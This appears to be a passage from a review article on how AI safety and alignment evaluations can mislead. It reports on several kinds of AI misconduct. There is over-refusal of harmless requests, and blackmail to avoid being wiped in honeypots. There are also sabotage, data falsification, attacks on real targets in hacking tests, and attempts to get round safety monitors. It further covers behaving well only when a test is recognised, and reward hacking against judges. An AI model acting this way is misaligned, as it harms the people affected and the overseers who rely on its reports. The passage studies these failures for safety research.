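| Harmful request | 95% | 15% |
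| Harmless request | 40% | 1% |

Adding alarming words raises the refusal rate by 80 percentage points for harmful requests and by 39 for harmless ones, an average of 59.5. Making the request harmful raises it by 55 points with the words and by 14 without them, an average of 34.5. The words therefore affect this model's refusals more than the harm does. A benchmark limited to harmful requests with alarming words (the top-left cell) would show only the 95% refusal rate.

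The cue-removal experiment tests the top-right cell. XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble its unsafe ones, compares the two cells on the left. For example, one safe prompt uses "kill" to mean stopping a Python process. Testing the bottom-right cell requires ordinary instructions. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) used 200 of these alongside AdvBench and found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 3.0% of the ordinary instructions before any further fine-tuning. This check can identify a model that refuses everything, but it can miss one that refuses any prompt containing an alarming word.

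Refusal can depend on how the reply begins, an even shallower cause than the words in the request. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested a version of Olmo-3-7B that had not yet learned to act as an assistant. When its reply began with "I'm sorry", it refused both safe and unsafe XSTest prompts. An opening built around "Okay" made its refusals more selective.

A model may over-refuse because its developer wants it to refuse borderline requests, including some harmless ones, and not because it has learned the wrong features. To tell whether it is being cautious or reacting to wording, a tester can compare harmless requests that carry the same risk and differ only in how alarming they sound. If the model refuses the alarming ones more often, it is reacting to the wording.

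A model can be very safe without a high rate of over-refusal. In the multilingual comparison, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B both gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of translated harmful requests, but GPT-OSS refused nine times as many harmless ones. Qwen refused 31.1% of harmless prompts placed inside a jailbreak template, compared with 3.5% without one, so the template itself seems to have become a cue to refuse. These over-refusal rates may be overestimates, because human experts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones.

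OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem by changing what training rewards. Its *safe-completion* training focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the resulting answers were at least as safe as those from refusal training in all four harm categories, and more helpful. Helpfulness improved most on malicious requests about illicit activities and sensitive information, where a model can often say something useful without giving operational details.

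### Guard classifiers

Guard classifiers can also learn surface features. Small ones take little compute to retrain, so researchers can hold out many datasets in turn. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets.

Fomin evaluated the classifiers in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation divides all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset contributes prompts to both training and testing. *Leave-one-dataset-out* testing trains on all the datasets except one and tests on that one. The scores are AUCs, where an AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5.

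| Language model supplying the activations | Cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation overstated performance by 8.0 to 16.5 points. A classifier can score well in cross-validation by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. On datasets with a real mixture of both labels, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training, so single-label datasets don't fully explain the overstatement.

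The combined leave-one-out AUC also pools scores from separately trained classifiers. If some classifiers give consistently higher scores than others, pooling can lower the AUC even when each classifier ranks its own prompts well. Accuracy on individual datasets avoids this problem, and it also fell, by 1 to 25 points on the six datasets with official test sets.

The choice of held-out dataset makes a large difference. With Llama's activations, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench when AdvBench was held out, but only 42.8% of HarmBench when HarmBench was held out. A developer who held out only AdvBench would have concluded that transfer was good. Fomin tried seven standard remedies for dependence on particular datasets, and the best improved the result by 0.7 points.

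*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten finished guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The best-known result is for Qwen3Guard-8B, whose accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. But 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones, and a guard can label harmless prompts correctly by letting nearly everything through. Young's totals allow an estimate, within a small range, of accuracy on harmful prompts alone.

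| Guard | All prompts, public | All prompts, new | Harmful only, public | Harmful only, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is still more than 50 points. LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported drop of 26 points nearly disappears, because it already missed nearly four fifths of the harmful public prompts. The comparison is therefore evidence of a large transfer failure for some guards, but not for all of them.

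The cause of the drop is also uncertain. The public prompts may have been in the guards' training data, but the new prompts also differ in style, with many presenting a request as ordinary business or research. Some of the new prompts' labels are debatable. In one example, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to access the vendor database, a question an honest supplier might well ask. Young acknowledges that the drop does not prove contamination.

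Guards that judge replies can learn a different shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the replies to harmful prompts in two training sets. None of the replies with refusal wording in WildGuardMix had a harmful label, and only 0.58% did in the other set. A guard trained on such data can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign that a reply is safe. All seven guards in the experiment passed some harmful replies because of refusal wording.

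More varied training data helps only partly. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) added more kinds of failure to the training data for guards. This reliably improved detection of some kinds absent from that data, including scheming by the model itself, but barely changed or even worsened detection of others.

### Written policies

Some developers put a written policy in the prompt instead of fixing every rule during training. Testing whether this works on unfamiliar policies requires a definition of "unfamiliar". Two policies are the same if every possible input gets the same verdict under both, even if their wording differs. Suppose training included one policy against helping with unlawful entry to homes and another against discussing prescription drugs. The table shows four possible test policies.

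| Test policy | What is new |
|---|---|
| "Do not assist with getting into houses illegally" | Only the wording |
| "Refuse help with illegal entry and all questions about prescription drugs" | The combination |
| "Explain lock-picking to trainee locksmiths, and refuse everyone else" | An exception that changes some verdicts |
| "Never reveal how a story ends" | The subject of the rule |

The first policy tests reading comprehension, and the second tests whether the model can apply two familiar rules at once. Only the last two require verdicts that the model would not have reached by applying the training policies.

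A new policy can be a weak test if it seldom changes the verdict. Suppose the locksmith policy and the original burglary policy disagree on 10% of the test prompts. A model that ignores the new policy and applies the old one will still score 90%. Reporting the score separately for the prompts where the policies disagree would reveal this, because the model would score zero on them. Running the test again without the policy text would also show how much the text contributes.

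*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image guards separately on policy families used in training and on policy definitions held out of training. It reports a score for each part as well as the average, so readers can see when a guard has learned the training policies but fails on the others.

A larger test for chat models has no such split. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, introduced SpecBench, which gives a model about 20 written rules for each of five uses, including children's stories and travel planning. It has 103 rules and 1,500 prompts. Roughly half of the rules concern safety, and the rest concern matters such as format and content. The score for each answer is

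(1 − v) × (0.3 + 0.7b)

where v is 1 if the answer breaks any safety rule and 0 otherwise, and b is the share of the relevant other rules that it follows. An unsafe answer scores zero. A model that refused everything, and so followed none of the other rules, would average 30%.

Most of the 33 models scored below 65%, and GPT-5-chat scored highest at 82.1%. Models with extra safety training were often safe because they refused. STAIR-Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 89.3% of prompts but followed only 36.9% of the other rules. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, built on the same base model, gave safe answers to 56.9% of prompts and followed 66.0% of the other rules. GPT-5-chat scored 93.7% on safety and 82.5% on the other rules, which Zhang and colleagues attribute largely to safe-completion training.

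Reasoning about the rules before answering also helped. Qwen3-14B scored 51.0% when it answered directly, 57.3% when it reasoned first, and 62.9% when a procedure made it consider the non-safety rules, then the safety rules, and then all of them together. The improvement required no training on the rules, so it is some evidence that the model was using the text of the rules it was given.

SpecBench cannot establish that models follow policies absent from their training. Its safety rules draw on OpenAI's published Model Spec and on existing lists of hazards, which developers may also have used for training. A model could obey many of these rules by repeating behavior learned in training. The children's stories and travel plans are new settings, but a rule against dangerous instructions may require the same decision there as in training.

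## What happens when alignment training resembles the alignment test?

Alignment training that closely resembles an alignment test can remove almost all of the misbehaviour on that test but leave much of it elsewhere. In one set of experiments, training that looked less like the test worked equally well on the test and transferred better to other situations. Even a good score on a test unlike the training is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned to recognise tests.

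Refusal training covers harmful requests from users. Alignment training also covers what a model does on its own initiative, for example when it has access to a company's email and could reach its goal dishonestly.

### Blackmail, sabotage and framing

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a case study in 2025 of how models from several companies behaved in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model reads and sends email for an organisation. It learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can either threaten to reveal the affair or let the wipe go ahead. Researchers call a scenario like this a *honeypot* because it offers a tempting way to misbehave.

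*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour away. Its main score averages results from three honeypots that test for blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Anthropic pretrained the models in these experiments before publishing the case study, so their pretraining data could not have included the published scenarios.

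When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its alignment data was chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned how to behave in the honeypots and fell back on expectations from pretraining, which included science fiction about badly behaved AI. In support of this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it was not named Claude. Some chat models that refuse harmful requests but carry them out through tools may have a similar gap in their training.

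### Training on similar scenarios

Anthropic first tried training on new scenarios that followed a template similar to the honeypots' and tested nearly the same properties. Claude generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats will be compared with a rival system, and emails from staff suggest sabotaging the rival.

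The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved on the three honeypots after different kinds of training.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, keeping only responses that resist the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that give ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
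| Users asking for advice about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In every response in the 30-million-token filtered set, the model resisted a temptation much like those in the test, yet training on these responses removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. To get better responses, Kutasov and colleagues generated them with added instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, then deleted the instructions before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss the model's ethical obligations, whereas in the earlier ones the model often just ignored the chance to misbehave.

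In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it. For example, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and suggests first finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Training on this data used about a twenty-eighth as many tokens as training on scenarios similar to the test, and matched the best result from those scenarios.

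Training on advice and training on scenarios similar to the honeypots each gained about 21 points on the honeypots, but only the advice data clearly improved results on an automated assessment that covers a wider range of failures. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on that assessment, ahead of models trained on the smaller and larger sets of similar scenarios. According to Kutasov and colleagues, training on similar scenarios did not reduce misalignment on held-out measures like this one.

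The advice data's lower resemblance to the test may not explain why it transferred better. Claude had rewritten each advice response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, training on advice left misbehaviour at 19%, compared with 15% for filtered scenarios similar to the test, so the unfamiliar format achieved little without good responses. The two datasets differ in format, who faces the dilemma, and how Claude produced the responses. Applying the same rewriting step to the similar scenarios would help separate these causes.

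The honeypots were also not strictly a held-out specification. The procedure for writing the advice data began with a summary of the behaviour that worried Anthropic, which was the model taking extreme action to advance its interests. The team also tried many versions of its datasets and measured the results on the honeypots. The automated assessment is better evidence of transfer, provided it did not also guide the choice of data.

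### Hiding misalignment without removing it

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to the test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Blackmail in a fictional office matters mainly because it suggests that a model would also do harm in untested situations. Training on near copies of the office scenario can stop the blackmail but leave the other harms, and the test result then no longer indicates them. Koretz's vocabulary test fails in the same way once someone teaches applicants the 40 words on it.

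Their example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on the similar scenarios (the other is Claude Haiku 4.5). Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate is close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. This fits the warning, but the comparison is not controlled, because the later models' training also differed in other ways. The experiments on copies of Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence, since the copies differed only in the data added.

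Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as a specific jailbreak, where the tested property is close to the complete requirement. They regard the honeypots, however, as a sample of a much broader failure.

Several of their other methods also worked without copying the test. Before chat training, they trained a base model (one that has had only pretraining) on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. A large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. They also added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat exercises. The tools were never useful for the task, but scores on the honeypots improved somewhat faster during training.

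All of this evidence comes from one company that trained and tested its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. Three honeypots are also a small sample of possible misbehaviour, however many times each one runs. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful autonomous actions that their tests miss, and they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

### Conditional misalignment

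Researchers can more easily find where misalignment remains after training if they start with a model that has a known fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) created such models using *emergent misalignment*. In this effect, reported in 2025, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaves in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The standard test for it is a set of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

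Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. They asked the eight questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The system prompt contains nothing harmful, but it resembles the insecure coding data.

Dubiński and colleagues report that after training on 10,000 good examples, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 0.1% of the time, and 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. They call the second rate ten times the first, but these figures give a ratio of about four. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is only about ten answers, so the exact ratio is uncertain. GPT-4o without any of this training gave no misaligned answers.

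The effect was much larger when the good and bad examples were in one dataset. With GPT-4o, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With the coding prompt, the rate was 25.0% for the same mixture and 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. A developer who used only the standard questions would have missed nearly all of the misalignment.

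The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the bad training examples, so that the behaviour seems expected. The model may then learn to misbehave only when told to. The method reduced misalignment on the standard questions, but Dubiński and colleagues brought it back with harmless system prompts, including an instruction to be "maximally truth-seeking".

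These remedies did reduce misalignment, often even when the cues were present. Dubiński and colleagues argue that the remedies remain useful if developers know their limits. Evaluators can ask each question in several forms, including some that resemble any suspect training data. Developers can do this more easily than outsiders because they know what the data contains.

Further training can also bring suppressed behaviour back. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang et al., 2026) started with a model that gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning on general safety data lowered this rate to 3.83%, but it rose to 7.21% after another 2,000 examples of insecure code and to 14.82% after 18,000.

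Some of this rise could be new learning rather than the return of a hidden behaviour, because the same kind of data originally caused the misalignment. Training an unaltered model on the same examples would help separate the two. Training on unrelated reasoning data barely changed the rate of misalignment. He and colleagues also tried a reinforcement learning method in which the model practises recovering from the middle of a misaligned answer. After this training, misalignment stayed below 2% at every amount of insecure code they tried.

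### Distance from the training data

If misalignment depends on cues from training, prompts that resemble the training data should bring out more of it. Li, Dai and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) with 12 pairings of a model and a harmful dataset, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They used 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way.

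They measured distance before the harmful training, in four steps.

1. Run the original model on the harmful dataset's prompts and record its internal activations, which are lists of numbers.
2. Average these lists to find the centre of the training data.
3. Run the same model on a test prompt and record its activations.
4. Calculate the distance as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the test prompt's activations and the centre.

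The distance is zero when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Li and colleagues then carried out the harmful training and had another model score each answer for "evilness" from 0 to 100. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation was only −0.07 for the original models, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that nearby prompts were already more likely to get harmful answers.

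The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged evilness over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result for each model's best-performing layer. In three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so distance may partly measure how much freedom a prompt allows. Open-endedness did not explain the result for insecure code.

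The format of the training data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%.

These experiments measured the spread of bad behaviour. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, a test close to the alignment data will overstate the improvement on more distant tasks. Anthropic's advice data had a large effect on honeypots that look very different from it. This may not be a counterexample, since the two could still be close in a model's activations, for example because both involve getting round human oversight. Measuring the distance between their activations would test this explanation.

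### Splitting the questions by source

Pretraining experiments can control the overlap more precisely because researchers choose all the data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the material about AI, including documents written by other models about AI systems that behave well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training tokens.

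The test has 4,174 questions on subjects such as deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from sources such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and 1,503 from textbook chapters. For each of the 2,671 questions, Tice and colleagues generated an average of 2,815 documents about AI systems taking the aligned action in similar situations. They generated no documents for the textbook questions.

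The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any chat training.

| Material about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

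Documents about aligned AI reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points on the matching questions and 34 on the held-out ones, so about 94% of the improvement transferred. Documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points on the matching questions and had no effect on the held-out ones.

This is strong evidence that the models did not just memorise answers to particular situations. It is weaker evidence of transfer to new properties, because the split holds out sources rather than properties. Both groups of questions cover similar risks, have the same two-choice format and come from the same model. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the baseline of 45% does not mean that the model had a strong tendency to misbehave. Part of the improvement could come from learning which of two answers sounds like good AI behaviour.

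Much of the effect survived later training. Both models went through the same fine-tuning and DPO, and were then tested with a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. The model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action on 9% of matching questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The aligned documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, and they lowered average performance on seven ability tests by two to four points.

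Without the special system prompt, the model trained on aligned documents became slightly more misaligned after chat training. Tice and colleagues suggest that the safety data matched the test poorly. The data came mainly from CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which concern harmful requests from users, while the test concerns an AI that deceives people or seeks power.

Tice and colleagues trained only one model for most conditions because of the cost. Their error bars show variation between question wordings, not between training runs. Models the size of theirs also can't carry out the long tool-use tasks in which Claude misbehaved.

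### Recognising the test

All of these results may instead reflect a model learning to recognise alignment tests and behave well when it sees one, without changing what it does in real use. Conditional misalignment shows that behaviour can depend on small cues in a prompt, and tests often contain such cues, such as an implausibly convenient email about an affair. Models might also learn to please whatever grades them, which raises separate questions about the judge.

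New test scenarios can't exclude this explanation if models can recognise them as tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models to reason about written principles against *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, with more than 180 environments in total, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

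The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. The researchers found that awareness of testing lowered the rate of covert actions and that a lack of awareness raised it. They concluded that this awareness might have caused at least part of the improvement, even though the tests were far from the training data.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a newer model, makes the connection with contamination explicit. OpenAI says that if a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, the evaluation can be treated much like one the model saw during training. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both using maximum reasoning.

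| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a safety monitor that has blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Tries to get round a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target outside the assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training finished, so none of their items could have been in the training data. It created no training environments to match the third test, although other parts of the training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. This rules out most instance overlap, but not property overlap or recognition.

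The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra's score of zero on OpenAI's planted targets therefore did not generalize to a closely related test from another source.

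Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Astra often considered that AISI's exercise might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly noticed errors in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the 12% would be weaker evidence of how it would act in real situations.

Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs in one simulated research task, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

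OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports alignment scores about the same as GPT-6 Astra's on most tests, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised it was being evaluated. If recognising a test improves a model's score, similar scores could hide slightly worse behaviour outside tests.

### Telling recognition from transfer

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time when it does not. Before training, it recognises 20% of tests, so its overall rate is

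0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%

After training, it recognises 80% of tests but behaves exactly as before in each case. The overall rate is now

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

The score has improved by nine points, but the model is no safer in real use, where it still misbehaves 20% of the time. If the training had transferred, the 20% rate for unrecognised tests would have fallen.

A developer can therefore report the two rates separately, but sorting runs by what the model wrote has two weaknesses. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The tests that models recognise may also differ from the ones they miss, for example by offering a weaker temptation. Changing what the model believes about the situation while keeping the task the same is more informative.

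AISI tried this after an incident in July 2026. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents with open internet access and some safety filters off took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model reasoned that the website hosting the project was probably real but seems to have treated the developers as part of the test.

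In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This counts against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought no real person was involved, unless it did not believe what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have improved because their training transferred, because they recognized the test, or both.

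Another approach is to make the test as similar as possible to real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from the same point with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Another model was shown pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked to pick the real one. It chose Astra's simulated continuation 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

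Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness. If expressed awareness had caused the improvement, the gap should have shrunk. Unexpressed awareness could still have contributed, and employees' coding tasks seldom tempt a model the way a honeypot does.

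## What if the same judge scores both training and evaluation?

A model trained against a judge can learn to produce whatever that judge passes, including answers it passes by mistake. If the same judge also scores the evaluation, those mistakes count as improvement, and testing with new prompts or for new properties won't reliably expose them. In several experiments that added a second judge, the training judge's scores kept rising after the second judge's scores had begun to fall.

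### From a property to a number

The property "the model declines requests for help with burglary" becomes a number only when a judge labels each reply as a pass or a fail. Let s be the share of replies that really satisfy the property, a the share of bad replies that the judge wrongly passes, and b the share of good replies that it wrongly fails. Then

score = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

Suppose 60% of a model's replies are good, and the judge passes 10% of bad replies and fails 5% of good ones. The judge then passes 61% of all replies, which is the model's score. If training raises the share of good replies to 80% and the judge's error rates stay the same, the score rises to 78%. But if the model instead learns to open every reply with an apology, and the judge then passes half of the bad replies, the score rises to 77% even though the share of good replies is still 60%.

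If the apology also raises the judge's scores on held-out fraud requests, the calculation will count that increase as transferred gain. Exploiting a shared judge can therefore look the same as a general improvement in safety.

Giving the judge a new definition of safety may not help much either. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the definition they were given differed from the one they already applied. A test of compliance with a new policy may therefore partly measure compliance with the judge's existing definition.

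A judge can be used in training to give rewards, filter the training data, or choose among finished models. In an example from factual question answering, *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions, to reward answers in training and to score answers on the SimpleQA benchmark. The paper used a different judge for a second benchmark, which gives some protection against errors specific to GPT-4o.

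### The proxy and the reference

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model trains against an imperfect judge. Their judges were *reward models*, which learn from comparisons between replies to predict which ones people prefer. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A small reward model then acted as the training judge, or *proxy*, and the large one supplied the reference score.

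Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy in two ways. *Best-of-n* generates n replies to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. To measure how far the replies had moved from the original model's, they used the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two models give every reply the same probability and grows as the probabilities diverge. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the reference score:

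best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls the early improvement and β controls how strongly further optimisation counteracts it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, then found that it also fit results up to n = 60,000.

The table shows an invented best-of-n example in which α = 1, β = 0.25 and, for simplicity, the proxy score equals d.

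| Replies per prompt (n) | KL divergence | Training judge's score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The reference score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, when n is about 150. A developer who saw only the training judge's score would keep increasing n, even though 10 replies per prompt give a higher reference score than 10,000.

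Random errors in the proxy don't easily explain the fall. In the simple noise model that Gao and colleagues analysed, the reference score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never drops. They attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. The experiment could not measure any gap between the reference model and what people want.

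### The same effect with newer judges

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve that describes it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with

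√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once log M is the smaller of the two, optimising harder cannot help, and more data helps only slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain would mean going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

Many developers now use a language model as the judge and give it a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested it on HealthBench-Hard, which has different prompts and rubrics written by physicians. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, scored the same replies.

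Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge cannot explain this, because it would shift a whole curve without making the two diverge. The stronger judge's errors could still have changed as the replies changed. Randomly dropping some criteria at each step raised this model's later reference scores by one to seven points on medical and science tests, but did not prevent the decline.

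In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined, every 25 training steps, the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted a new pass as wrong if all three judges on a reference panel rejected it. On medical prompts, the share of new passes that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A common error was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion.

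Training with a better judge did not make up for omissions in the rubric. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original model when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Changing the judge while keeping the rubric therefore does not remove the overlap between the properties used in training and those used in evaluation.

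According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, a judge's error rate matters less than whether a model can learn to trigger its errors. In one study it describes, randomly flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from about 76% to 72%. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

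### Models that follow the grader

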